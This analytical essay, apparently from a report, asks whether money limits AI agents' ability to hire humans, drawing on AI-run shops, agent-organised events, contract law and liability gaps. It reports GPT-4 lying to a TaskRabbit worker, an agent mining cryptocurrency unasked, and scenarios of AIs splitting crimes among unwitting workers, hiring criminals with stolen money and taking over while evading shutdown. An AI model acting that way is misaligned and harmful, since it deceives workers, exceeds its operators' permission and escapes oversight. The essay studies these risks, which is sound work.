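Andon Labs has since set up a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona manages human baristas. So the arrangement can be repeated, at least by a company that runs such businesses as experiments. There is no similar evidence yet from an employer that needs its shop to make money.

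### Assistants with people behind them

Firms that sell AI assistants have commercial reasons to pay people for work the software passes to them. Duckbill, Dazzle and Wajo sell assistants that arrange appointments, repairs and purchases, and all three use human workers when the software can't do a task reliably, according to a summary of a CNBC report by the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg.

A customer of Dazzle, former Yahoo chief executive Marissa Mayer's company, wanted a new roof, a window repair and a glass table top. The AI mixed up the types of glass and began checking whether the table top would fit the window. A human worker noticed the mistake and took over. Wajo's workers make phone calls and also solve CAPTCHAs, the task GPT-4 tried to hire somebody for in 2023.

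Duckbill offers an API through which other companies' software can send tasks to its human workers. Duckbill splits each task into smaller parts that people can do reliably. An agent whose developer has an account could presumably use these workers without holding any money, much as RentAHuman's enterprise customers can hire first and pay later.

In these firms, it is mainly the customers who may not know that people are involved. If they think they are dealing only with software, they may reveal things they wouldn't tell a stranger, and a worker who takes over the task may then see that information. Dazzle and Duckbill say they vet their workers.

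The assistant firms are the best evidence that people will regularly work for AI systems that don't pay them, because the firms' businesses depend on such work. But they provide little evidence about physical work, since most of the tasks that Vesti.bg describes involve phone calls, checking and judgment. It is also debatable whether the workers act for an AI system at all, since the customer wants the roof fixed, the firm pays the worker, and the software only decides that a person is needed.

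### Curiosity brings people to a park

AI Digest, a project that demonstrates what AI systems can do, runs the AI Village, where several models work towards a shared goal. Each model has its own computer and internet access, and they talk in a group chat that the public can join. In 2025 the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. On 18 June, 23 people met in Dolores Park in San Francisco to hear it, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*.

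The agents had no money. OpenAI's o3 made up a budget and used it to look for a venue, until another agent learned that one place would cost $7,500. AI Digest's staff eventually told the agents to pick a park, and found somebody to livestream the event. Two days before the event, the agents had eight sign-ups, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025). They still needed a person to run the event on site.

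The day before the event, Larissa Schiavo saw a post by one of the agents and offered to help. She writes in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she knew AI agents had organised the event and agreed mostly because she was curious what would happen. She worked with Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious, but she doubted that the models would feel anything about the event. She also hoped to set an example of people cooperating with AI systems when little was at stake. After promising to come, she felt obliged to do so.

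Schiavo brought a laptop and a satellite internet connection and read the story aloud, while the audience voted on what should happen next. Most of the audience were people she knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, though one person had flown in from Texas. The agents' post clearly attracted Schiavo, but it is impossible to say how many of the others came because of the agents and how many came because of her.

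Lack of money did stop the agents from ordering Schiavo a cheese pizza as a thank-you. They tried one delivery site after another without a card. For a follow-up event, Schiavo offered to spend $100 on supplies and Eleos offered $250, but Schiavo wasn't willing to trust an agent with her credit card. Sympathetic people may therefore buy what an agent requests long before they let it hold any money.

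A year later, AI Digest gave a new group of agents $1,000 and a week of Schiavo's time to organise another event in San Francisco. She could spend the money when the agents asked and object to anything she thought was a bad idea, so the agents were at the first level of financial autonomy. According to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), she signed the rental agreement for a venue, did the shopping and tested the equipment. More than 70 people said they would come, but only 15 did.

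The second event had newer models, a budget and an experienced organiser, yet it drew fewer people than the first. The venue and programme also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one change. But if people came mainly out of curiosity, attendance would be expected to fall once an event organised by AI agents was no longer new. Both audiences also came from a city where unusually many people work on AI or are interested in it.

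### Goodwill towards a cause

In February 2026, AI Digest asked the agents to get a park cleaned. Picking up litter is physical and rather unpleasant, and the agents had nothing to offer in return. They chose Devoe Park in New York and the San Francisco park where the story reading was held.

According to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, the agents' formal requests for human helpers got no reply for days. They had more success with articles about why parks get dirty, and one volunteer cited such an article as the reason for signing up. A volunteer named Alice also promoted the project on the social network Tumblr. Thirteen people signed up, ten of them for New York. The agents postponed the San Francisco clean-up because the city's parks department wanted three to four weeks' notice.

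The best evidence of actual work came from Alice, who cleaned a park in Philadelphia before the planned day and sent before-and-after photographs. AI Digest's account of the project, which was written by an AI model and carries a warning about possible errors, gives no turnout for the New York clean-up. At the June event's attendance rate, only two of the ten people who signed up would have come, although people who sign up to collect litter are probably more serious than people who accept a party invitation.

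The volunteers presumably liked the idea of a clean park before any agent wrote to them. An agent can use such goodwill when people already share its goal, and people do return to unpleasant work year after year for a cause they care about. But nobody is likely to feel that way about clearing a company's jammed vending machine. Alice's posts suggest that she also liked the idea of AI inspiring people to do kind things, a motive that might carry over to other tasks, but she is only one person.

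### Can an agent give orders?

The evidence from Andon Labs' businesses suggests that an agent has weak authority over the employees it manages, so it may not be able to get them to do things just by telling them to. The part-time employee said the agent Luna was "a damn near non-entity" as a supervisor, according to Pirate Wires.

His colleague apparently didn't take the agent seriously either. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that this employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy, and over several months it gave warnings and arranged extra training, but then it lost track of the policy and took no further action. In August, Andon Labs asked it to look up its own rules and judge whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

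A human manager can also fail to get someone to work on time, but Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner. Employees have less reason to follow instructions if they see that ignoring them has no consequences, and this employee faced none until people stepped in.

Employees can also refuse an instruction that looks absurd or dangerous. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how the agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas later displayed some of Mona's purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

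These stories involve two employees and one group of baristas, all at businesses where the owner tells people that they are part of an experiment. Workers might obey an agent more readily in a large company that enforced the agent's decisions automatically, for instance by cutting the pay of anyone who arrived late, but the agent's authority would still come from the company.

An agent without an employer's backing can only ask or insist. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, an agent pressed a real software maintainer, who refused.

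### Who supplied the money and the trust

In most of these cases the agent depended on somebody else's name as well as somebody else's money:

| Case | Who supplied the money | Whose account or name people relied on | What people knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskRabbit test, 2023 | ARC Evals, through a debit card | An account in a false name, on a site that handles payment | The worker heard that the client was a person with poor eyesight |
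| Story in the park, June 2025 | Nobody paid the helpers | AI Digest and, for her friends, Schiavo | AI agents had organised it |
| Park clean-up, February 2026 | Nobody paid the volunteers | The agents' own project and Alice | AI agents had organised it |
| Event in San Francisco, June 2026 | AI Digest | Schiavo, who signed for the venue | AI agents had organised it |
| Andon Market, from April 2026 | Andon Labs | Andon Labs, as the legal employer | Some applicants didn't know at first that the manager was an AI |
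| Assistant firms, 2026 | The firms | The firms | Customers may not know that a person is involved |

People did physical work without any pay in only three of these cases. Two were one-evening gatherings meant to be fun, at least for the audience, and the third was a short clean-up for a cause. An operator paid for all the work that went on for months. An AI system therefore doesn't have to pay people itself to get them to work, but every case so far fits a weaker claim, that somebody has to pay for ongoing work if the workers don't enjoy it or believe in it.

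None of the cases involved much danger. An operator's wages could probably get people to do risky work, since roofers and miners already do it for money. But the operator would have to agree to the job, and as the legal employer it would be responsible for injuries. An agent would therefore have trouble using its operator's payroll for a job the operator would forbid. People who help out of curiosity seem even less likely to take such jobs. Schiavo agreed to read a story in a park partly because the stakes were low, and planned to veto any odd item on the agents' shopping list.

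An agent could get around an operator or a cautious volunteer by hiding the purpose of a task. A courier who thinks a parcel contains books will carry it like any other. Physical dangers that the worker can see, such as a damaged roof, are harder to hide. A lie also tends to work only until the person finds out, though an agent that can write to thousands of strangers may need each of them only once. The only deliberate lie to a worker in these cases is GPT-4's claim about its eyesight, after which the worker gave it one CAPTCHA answer that it never used.

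People may also do what an AI system asks because they want the result themselves, like the driver who photographs a damaged car for an insurer's AI agent or the people who sent tokens to Truth Terminal for the publicity. People with this motive can be willing to do repeated and unpleasant work without payment. Someone with a large insurance claim will fill in a lot of forms, for example, but the agent can't choose what that person wants.

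## Who owns an agent's money, and who answers for what it buys?

Luna, the agent that manages Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, paid painters with Andon Labs' money. Luna can't own money, because an AI system isn't a legal person, and only a legal person can own property, be a party to a contract or be sued. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999), a model for US state laws on electronic contracts, defines a person as an individual, a company, a trust, a government body or another "legal or commercial entity". Its official comments call a program that acts by itself a tool of whoever uses it.

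Ownership is usually clear because the operator opens the account or wallet and puts the money in. It is harder to settle when sealed hardware generates the private key and nobody can read it. Suppose a snack machine holds 2,000 USDC in such a wallet, and a supplier is owed $300. The machine doesn't own the USDC, which most likely belongs to the person who installed the machine and whose snacks it sold.

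The supplier can sue that person, and a court can order them to pay, but an order to the program would achieve nothing. The owner would have to find $300 elsewhere because the 2,000 USDC would be out of reach, and they might also owe tax on the machine's profits. A court might get Circle to freeze the tokens, but this wouldn't pay the supplier. Giving a program sole control of a wallet therefore gives it no rights, and the owner still owes the debts but can't use the wallet's money to pay them.

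Ownership of donations is less clear, because nobody can legally give money to something that can't own it. A court would probably ask whom the donor meant to benefit, and that would often be the operator.

An operator can't avoid responsibility by proving that only the program had the key. Under the act's comments, a machine's signature belongs to the person operating or programming it, and a public and private key pair counts as evidence of who that person is. But a blockchain signature contains no name, so a supplier who has dealt only with an address must first find the person behind it.

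### Contracts made by software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets two programs make a contract even if no person knows what they agreed. If a user's agent books a $250 flight through an airline's website, the contract is between the user and the airline. The user can't escape it by arguing that no human agreed to this flight, because under the act's comments the necessary intention comes from the decision to program and use the machine. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide from the law firm Proskauer, reports that every state except New York has adopted the act. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* copies the rule on automated contracts almost word for word.

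The drafters assumed that programs would follow preset instructions, but they foresaw AI that could learn and write its own. They suggested that courts might then read the definition of an electronic agent differently. An operator could therefore argue that a modern AI agent is more than a tool. A court seems unlikely to accept this argument from someone who chose to let the agent shop, because the seller would then have nobody to collect from.

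Outside the US, the United Nations commission on trade law offers countries a model law that deals with this problem directly (UNCITRAL, 2025). It covers systems that may respond differently to the same input, as language models often do. Unless the parties to a contract agree otherwise, the law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. That person can't disown the action merely because the result was unexpected.

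The model law makes an exception for obvious mistakes. The other party can't rely on an agent's action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Suppose a user wants to pay $25 for a photograph of a shopfront. If the agent offers $40, the user has to pay $40, because the worker has no reason to suspect an error. If it offers $25,000, the worker should realise that something has gone wrong.

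The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. European lawyers are also drafting contract terms that businesses could adopt without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) appeared in May as a working draft that the European Law Institute had not yet approved.

The US act leaves an agent's errors to the ordinary law of mistake, which often gives a similar result when the other side had reason to notice. The act gives special protection only to an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. Suppose a worker means to ask an agent for $150 but types $15, and the agent accepts without giving her a chance to correct the price. She can withdraw if she promptly reports the mistake, returns anything she received and hasn't benefited from it.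 If the agent had shown her a confirmation screen, she too would have to rely on the law of mistake.

### Who bears the loss from a mistaken purchase?

Contract law treats a purchase the same way whether the agent pays by card or in USDC. The difference is in how easily the buyer can get money back. For a consumer whose agent buys a desk lamp, the usual results in the US would be:

| What goes wrong | Who bears the loss with a credit card | Who bears the loss with USDC |
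|---|---|---|
| The agent picks an ugly lamp | The user, unless the shop accepts returns | The user, unless the shop accepts returns |
| The shop sends a broken lamp | The shop, if the user wins a dispute | The user, unless the shop refunds the money or a court orders it to |
| The shop takes more than the agreed price | The shop, if the user wins a dispute | The user, if the wallet signed for the higher amount and the shop won't refund it |
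| A thief uses stolen payment credentials | Mostly the bank or the shop | Usually the user |

A user who receives a broken lamp is legally entitled to a remedy in either case. But if the lamp was paid for in USDC, the user may have to sue the shop to get one, which is rarely worthwhile for an $80 lamp and may be impossible if the seller is known only by a wallet address.

US federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card use to $50, but this probably won't help someone whose agent merely chose badly. By giving the agent access to the card, the user authorised it to buy things. The authorisation is even clearer with ChatGPT Wallet, because the user approves each basket.

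A purchase that breaks the user's instructions is a harder case. Suppose the user sets an $80 limit in a chat message and the agent buys a $95 lamp. The shop never saw the message, so it can reasonably assume the agent had permission, and the user will probably have to pay. If the agent had presented an AP2 mandate with an $80 limit, the shop could have seen that the price was over the limit. A mandate the seller can read may therefore shift the loss to them.

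Lobstar Wilde's operator might have had a good claim against the stranger to whom the agent gave too much, because courts can order people to return money they received by mistake. But the operator would have had to identify the stranger and sue before the money was gone.

### Could an agent have its own company?

Companies are legal persons without being human, so some lawyers have asked whether an AI system could use one as a shell. The company would own the money and sign contracts, and the AI system would make the company's decisions.

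The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen described such a "personless corporation" in 1986. In JURIST's summary, the company gradually replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back all its shares, until it has no owner. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this and that outsiders would hardly notice.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed a quicker method in 2014, using a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. It has four steps:

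1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person transfers money or other property to the company.
4. The person resigns, leaving the company with no members.

The program would still own nothing, but it would control a company that could own money, hire people and sue them. The last step is the weak point because, under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule, but the lawyer Matthew Scherer disagreed. Scherer's objection seems persuasive, because to accept Bayern's reading a court would have to conclude that legislators had created ownerless companies by accident. Without a court decision in Bayern's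 favour, anyone who relies on the method risks having the company dissolved.

The method may be undesirable even if it works. Fines and prison deter the people who run companies because those people have something to lose, but a memberless company has no such people. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has warned that this would make companies run by algorithms attractive for crime. A victim could also collect only what the company had, so if it held $500 and caused $50,000 of damage, the victim would recover at most 1%.

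A trust keeps a person involved, because a trustee legally owns the property and must use it for somebody's benefit or for a stated purpose. Many US states allow trusts for the care of a pet, with a person who can go to court if the trustee misuses the money. A trust for an AI system could work similarly, although legislators might have to permit it first. The trustee could refuse to make payments, so the agent would have less financial autonomy than one with a prepaid card. Truth Terminal's foundation is a similar arrangement.

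*The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses a newer proposal called an "A-corp", a legal entity that would contain all of one user's agents. It would make contracts and spend money for the user, who would have a unique ID. Software can copy itself, split and disappear, which makes it hard to tell which agent signed a contract, and the A-corp is meant to solve this problem. A court could fine the A-corp and, if necessary, bankrupt it. That would deter misuse only if the user kept enough money in it or had to pay what it couldn't, so the paper still argues that users should be directly liable.

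### Who is the client when an agent posts a job?

According to Clubic, RentAHuman describes itself as an intermediary and leaves tax and insurance to its users. Its terms make the client responsible for the agent and for paying the workers, which matches the rules on automated contracts. A person or company therefore owes the worker's pay even when an agent arranges the job.

A legal claim against a client helps a worker only if she can find the client. An agent can register on RentAHuman with just a name and an email address, and few people would sue a stranger abroad over $25. Escrow helps more because the money is set aside before the work starts, but it protects her less if the platform accepts no responsibility when escrow fails. AI Agent Store's *Terms of Service*, which cover a marketplace with blockchain escrow, disclaim liability for non-payment and for money lost through faulty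 smart contracts.

Whether the client is also the worker's employer affects rights such as the minimum wage. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* called its workers independent contractors, not employees of Amazon or of the people who posted tasks. Courts may consider how the work is done rather than rely on such labels. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber tightly controlled their routes, fares and access to the app. According to JURIST, an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026, and France's highest court reversed its earlier position in July 2025 after Uber changed its app.

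JURIST's commentary argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies the work, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee. That argument fits someone who takes instructions from the same agent every day, but it is much weaker for a single errand, because customers often give detailed instructions without becoming employers. Someone who orders a wedding cake may specify every flower on it, but the baker is still running a business. Most jobs on RentAHuman look more like the cake order, although a client who used an agent to direct the same people for months could well be their employer.

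If there is an employer, it would be the client, or the platform if it controls the work closely enough, because the agent can't be one.

### One crime, three unknowing workers

The law can make the operator pay what a contract requires, even if the agent did something unexpected. But serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, such as intent or knowledge. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, which mainly discusses UK law, argues that this requirement creates a "responsibility gap". The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004 for cases where a machine causes harm and nobody had enough control over it to be responsible.

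English law has long treated someone who commits a crime through a person unaware of it, called an innocent agent, as if he had committed it himself. In one case the paper cites, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she unknowingly handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the man of murder, but not his wife.

An AI system can use the same division of labour on a larger scale. Suppose an agent secretly tracks where a particular person goes, in a way that amounts to stalking. It gives three workers one short errand each, to observe something ordinary in a public place. None of them knows about the others or has any reason to be suspicious. Who is guilty depends mostly on what the operator wanted:

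| Situation | The operator | The workers |
|---|---|---|
| The operator asked for the tracking | Guilty, through three innocent agents | Not guilty |
| The operator asked for something lawful, such as delivering court papers, and the agent chose to track the person | Probably not guilty, for lack of intent | Not guilty |
| Nobody can identify the operator | Beyond reach, whatever they intended | Not guilty |
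| The operator asked for the tracking, and one worker realises the purpose but carries on | Guilty | That worker may be guilty as an accessory |

The agent can't be guilty in any of these situations. Splitting up the task hides the plan from the workers and may make the crime harder to discover, but it doesn't protect an operator who asked for the crime. If the agent devised the plan itself, there may be nobody to convict. The operator would probably still owe the three workers their fees, because the contracts don't depend on whether the operator expected the errands.

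The paper's count makes the liability gap look larger than it is. It examines the user, agent, developer and worker in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in 1, may be liable depending on matters such as knowledge in 10, and is not liable in 9. But the AI agent accounts for 5 of those 9, since it can never be liable. One party's innocence also doesn't leave a gap if somebody else is guilty, as in the apple case, where the wife's acquittal left no crime unpunished.

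The real gap is therefore in cases where an agent goes beyond a lawful request or the operator is anonymous. Agents do sometimes go beyond their instructions, and the paper cites an Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency during training without being asked. Anonymous operators are a more familiar problem, because people have always committed crimes that the police couldn't trace to them. The paper also warns that workers may be the only people the police can identify, which would tempt prosecutors to stretch the law to reach them.

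A victim could also sue the operator for negligence, which doesn't require intent. The victim would have to show that the operator could have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable care. JURIST's commentary stresses that an agent with a broad goal may give an instruction its operator couldn't have predicted. The operator could argue this in its defence, but the argument should weaken over time, because an operator who has read about agents breaking rules will find it hard to call the next case unforeseeable. Even an operator who can't predict the exact errands can know that an agent with a budget and access to strangers needs limits.

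To close the gap, the paper considers treating operators like keepers of dangerous animals, who can be liable for harm the animal does even if they didn't intend it. In the tracking case, the person who started the agent and could have restricted it would be responsible. The paper acknowledges that the rule might not cover an agent that had never behaved dangerously before.

The paper also proposes holding workers strictly liable, without proof of fault, where a risk is common knowledge. That seems much less fair, because a worker paid $25 to observe one public place can't see the other two errands, while the operator could have looked at all three.

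## Is money the constraint that binds?

An AI system can get people to do physical work without paying them itself. Andon Labs pays the staff of the shop that Luna manages, and a volunteer cleaned a park for agents that had nothing to offer her. But somebody usually has to pay when the work is long or dull.

Money isn't sufficient either. The agents that ran 15 businesses for Andon Labs in November had most of their money left but still needed human help. A funded agent can sometimes get physical work done. Luna hired painters by phone, for example, but it had a company's backing.

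Whether money is the binding constraint depends on the job. If an agent already has a marketplace account and wants simple errands done, more money will probably get more of them done. If the work is long or secret, the agent's skill or workers' willingness to do the job is likely to limit the agent before money does.

### The case for money

Fewer people came out of curiosity to the AI Village's second event in San Francisco than to its first. Pay loses less of its effect with repetition, because someone who took a photograph for $25 last week has the same reason to take another today. It also works on strangers who don't care about the result, and an agent can offer it to 100 people almost as easily as to one. The agent doesn't have to explain why it wants the task done, and the listing for the €9 walk in Porto gave no explanation.

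Mehta and Deshkumar think security researchers should now ask "What can AI agents pay a human to do?" as well as what agents can do themselves. They compare RentAHuman to CAPTCHA-solving services, where people have worked for as little as $1 per thousand puzzles. They also cite research from the early 2010s that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a site for hiring people online, involved abuse such as opening accounts in bulk. Those jobs were online and the clients were presumably people, but the finding suggests that modest pay attracts workers to tasks few would do as a favour.

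Reppel and Nickerson's complaint that agents "hit a wall" without money is about trades and web services, not hiring people. Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* reports that in July 2024 Truth Terminal posted a plan to use part of Andreessen's grant to "pay some humans to help me out". No account of the episode mentions any hiring.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagines AI systems that can do anything a person can do from a computer, and assumes for the sake of argument that they all want to overthrow humanity. He estimates that whoever built the first such system could run several hundred million copies for a year with the computing power used to create it. The copies could make money by trading and get people to rent servers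 and property for them. Since the property would officially belong to people, the authorities might not notice anything wrong.

According to a footnote, an AI system could sign a contract digitally and pay by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency. But the systems in the essay recruit people not only with payment but also through deception, threats and sincere promises of better treatment after the takeover. In this scenario they have the skill first, and use it to make money through trading and research. The essay supports the view that money would be very useful to a hostile AI system, but not that a lack of money is what holds such a system back.

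Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast, that an AI system could steal cryptocurrency and use it to hire people for physical tasks. He pointed out that North Korea already funds itself partly by stealing money online. Patel objected that opening a bank account takes a physical person, and asked how an AI system could set up the employment contracts. Shulman replied that it could contact people electronically and hire criminals under false pretences. He accepted that even tens of billions of stolen dollars wouldn't build a national army.

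Patel's objection is weaker now for small payments, because an agent can send stablecoins without a bank account, but it still applies to payroll or a lease. Shulman also expects an AI system to combine bribes with threats and offers of technology, partly because people put up "a lot of resistance to persuasion". He and Karnofsky are both describing systems far more capable than those of 2023, so their arguments are not evidence about what limits agents today.

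### A model with $1,000

Money is the binding constraint only when more money would get more done and relaxing any other limit wouldn't. If an agent can pay for 20 photographs a day but can check only 8, a larger budget won't get it more checked photographs. Checking is the binding constraint until the agent can check 20 a day.

The same reasoning works for a marketplace. An agent has a budget *B*, and each job costs *c*. It advertises *L* places, and the fill rate is *f*. The number of jobs it gets done is the smaller of:

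*B* / *c* and *f* × *L*

At RentAHuman's median pay of $25, a job costs $29.50 with the site's 18% fee, so $1,000 covers 33 jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar's data gives two fill rates, 2.4% and 0.8%. The table shows what happens when the agent's budget doubles:

| Places advertised | Fill rate | Jobs done with $1,000 | Jobs done with $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.4% | 12 | 12 |
| 500 | 0.8% | 4 | 4 |
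| 1,350 | 2.4% | 33 | 33 |
| 1,350 | 0.8% | 11 | 11 |
| 5,000 | 2.4% | 33 | 67 |
| 5,000 | 0.8% | 33 | 40 |

To spend its $1,000, the agent must advertise about 1,350 places at the higher fill rate, or about 4,100 at the lower one. If it advertises fewer, a larger budget won't let it hire more people. An agent that posted 500 places at the lower rate would spend $118 and have $882 left over.

### Why the fill rate doesn't settle it

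Money looks unimportant in the model only because the model treats the fill rate as outside the posters' control. On RentAHuman, the fill rate depends largely on the posters, because a place counts as filled only after the poster accepts somebody. Applicants were plentiful, and many posters may never have meant to pay.

An agent that really wanted 33 photographs could accept a suitable applicant for each. If it did, it would need only 33 places, and money would be the binding constraint from the start. The same data fits two opposite conclusions, depending on why the places stayed empty.

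The rate also depends on what one counts, because a few huge listings dominate the total. Of the 303 listings, 48 had led to a hire. At that rate, the agent would need about 210 listings to fill its 33 jobs if it posted each job separately. The number needed may be lower, because 168 of the listings were still open when Mehta and Deshkumar collected them, and some may have led to hires later.

A comparison between the site's channels is more informative:

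| How the poster connected | Views that led to an application | Places filled |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| API | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| MCP | 4.8% | 0.3% |

People who looked at a listing were almost as likely to apply if it came through the API or MCP as if it was posted on the website. But posters on the website filled about three times as large a share of their places, so the difference arose mostly after people applied. Agents may have chosen badly among applicants, or their operators may not have approved the payment. Developers may also have been trying out the connection in the site's first weeks and never wanted the work. Only if the last explanation is right could agents who want the work still be short of money.

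A low fill rate could also hide a shortage of money. Suppose an agent needs a photograph from a remote village, and nobody there will go out for $25 but somebody will for $100. With the fee, that job costs $118, so $1,000 buys 8 photographs. At $25 the agent gets none, however many places it advertises. A larger budget would solve the problem if the agent used it to raise the pay.

### Limits that money can buy off

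More money would help with some of the other problems that stop an agent. For example, if it can't tell whether a photograph is genuine, it can pay a second worker to visit the same shop and compare the two photographs. That doubles the cost to $59, so $1,000 buys 16 checked photographs instead of 33 unchecked ones.

Money can also help an agent overcome distrust. A worker who doubts that a program will pay may accept if the agent pays half in advance, though the agent then loses $12.50 whenever somebody takes the advance and disappears. But a higher offer can also make distrust worse. The reporter who was offered $110 by an agent to deliver flowers became more wary as the messages kept coming, and an offer of $1,000 from a stranger for the same errand would seem even more suspicious.

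PYMNTS compares agents to websites, which use certificates to show visitors that they are genuine, and argues that agents will need something similar. It quotes a director of SPACE ID, a digital identity company with a commercial interest in that view. With a verified name, the worker would know who is behind the agent and whom to sue, but not whether the agent's instructions make sense.

Legal identity is harder to buy, because a person or company has to sign for the agent. Money can help, as when a client pays a lawyer to form a company, but somebody still has to agree to take responsibility. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that an agent can use hiring sites such as Fiverr and Upwork only after its user supplies card details or a login. An operator who hands over a card therefore supplies both money and a legal identity, which makes it easy to credit the money with what the identity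 made possible.

Lack of skill is the limit that money relaxes least, because an agent can't buy good judgment about what to spend on. It can hire a human manager, but it still has to choose and supervise that person. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents up to the end of August, concludes that the evidence for agents' growing range of actions is stronger than the evidence that they finish tasks reliably, recover from mistakes or produce results that outsiders can check. It cites τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, in which a system that sometimes completed a task was much less dependable when it had to succeed every time.

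Zhu and Cai also warn that not every improvement in an agent makes it more autonomous. A better model may choose better actions, and new software may give the agent more tools, but neither necessarily makes the agent's work easier to verify. Access to a marketplace is one such tool. It lets the agent send instructions to a stranger in Nairobi but doesn't make those instructions clearer.

More than one limit can hold an agent back at once. Suppose an agent pays for 33 photography jobs, but a quarter of its instructions are so unclear that the worker photographs the wrong thing. It gets about 25 usable photographs. A larger budget would get it more, but so would clearer instructions, at no extra cost. Money is then not strictly the binding constraint, because relaxing another limit would also raise the result. The same is probably true of most real jobs, even those where money matters a great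 deal.

### A photograph, a month of laboratory work and a crime

Photographing a shopfront is close to the best case for the claim that money is what limits an agent's hiring. The job takes a few minutes, almost anyone nearby can do it, and the agent can check most of the result from the picture. If the agent's operator has already given it an account and permission to spend, money is almost all it still needs to get another photograph. The main exception is in places with few workers nearby.

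Money does limit an agent at first if it wants to hire a technician for a month of laboratory work. If she charges $25 an hour and works 160 hours, her work costs $4,720 with an 18% fee, before any laboratory space or materials. An agent with $1,000 can't afford that. With $5,000, it can pay her, but then it has to give her useful instructions every day.

If the work consists of 20 daily steps, and one wrong step ruins the experiment, the agent's chance of success falls quickly with its error rate:

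| Share of daily instructions that are right | Chance that all 20 are right | Average wages and fees per successful month |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | about $13,200 |
| 99% | 82% | about $5,800 |

The last column assumes that the agent pays for a full month each time and repeats the work until it succeeds. Improving its instructions from 95% to 99% cuts the cost by more than half. Mistakes can cost less in real experiments, because a good technician notices them and can repeat a step. But the calculation also assumes that the agent knows when an experiment has failed. If it doesn't, it may stop after a wrong result with money left in its budget.

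Automated laboratories don't remove this problem. Zhu and Cai judge that the evidence shows agents can work within set bounds, but doesn't show that they can safely be left unattended. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for agents to find and operate programmable devices. An agent with access to such equipment may need a technician for fewer tasks, so it could do more with the same money, but it would still have to choose the right experiment.

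For crime, pay has one clear advantage over persuasion, which is that an agent with money can choose the task first and then look for a worker, while one that relies on encouragement has to find somebody already inclined to do the task. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who was planning to kill the Queen in 2021 and told a chatbot. The chatbot encouraged him, and the judge found this was part of the reason he went ahead. But he was mentally ill and already intent on the killing, so the chatbot didn't choose him or the crime.

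Many people may be willing to take suspicious jobs. On RentAHuman, an offer of $60 for help with one-time login codes drew 79 applications, and 35 people applied to open verified accounts on a financial platform for $150 each. Workers' refusal may therefore be a weaker barrier than one might hope. But applying is free, and some applicants may not have understood what the poster wanted or may have backed out later. People who apply to open an account also might not agree to hurt someone.

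An agent could keep workers from openly refusing by splitting the crime into smaller jobs. In one scenario in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a user wants to rob a bank, and the agent hires people to rent a van, drive it and teach the user to pick locks. But the agent has to plan the robbery, divide it so that no job looks suspicious, and react when a worker is late, which takes much more skill than ordering 33 separate photographs. A worker who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids asking may also be guilty, which gives cautious people a reason to leave.

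Hiring more people also increases the risk of exposure. If each worker independently has a 1% chance of reporting the plan, the chance that at least one of 33 does so is 28%. With 330 workers, it is 96%. An agent that spends extra money on hiring more people can thus make a secret plan less likely to succeed. It could instead pay a few people more, but high pay for an odd errand tends to raise questions. For crimes that need several people, secrecy and planning are more likely than money to be the binding constraint.

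### More capable agents and unwilling operators

Better models should first ease the limits set by an agent's skill and its ability to check work. An agent that writes clear instructions and spots faked photographs gets more from each worker, so it can use a larger budget well. Money may then limit ordinary errands more than it does now, because the agent's plans would grow faster than its budget.

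Money would probably stop being the binding constraint if the same agents also learned to earn it. All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' test lost money, but a model good enough to direct a technician for a month might also be good enough to sell something at a profit. In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems reach that point, and the main risk to them is that people will notice them and shut down their servers. Money may therefore be the binding constraint mainly during a middle period, when agents can manage workers but can't yet earn enough to pay them.

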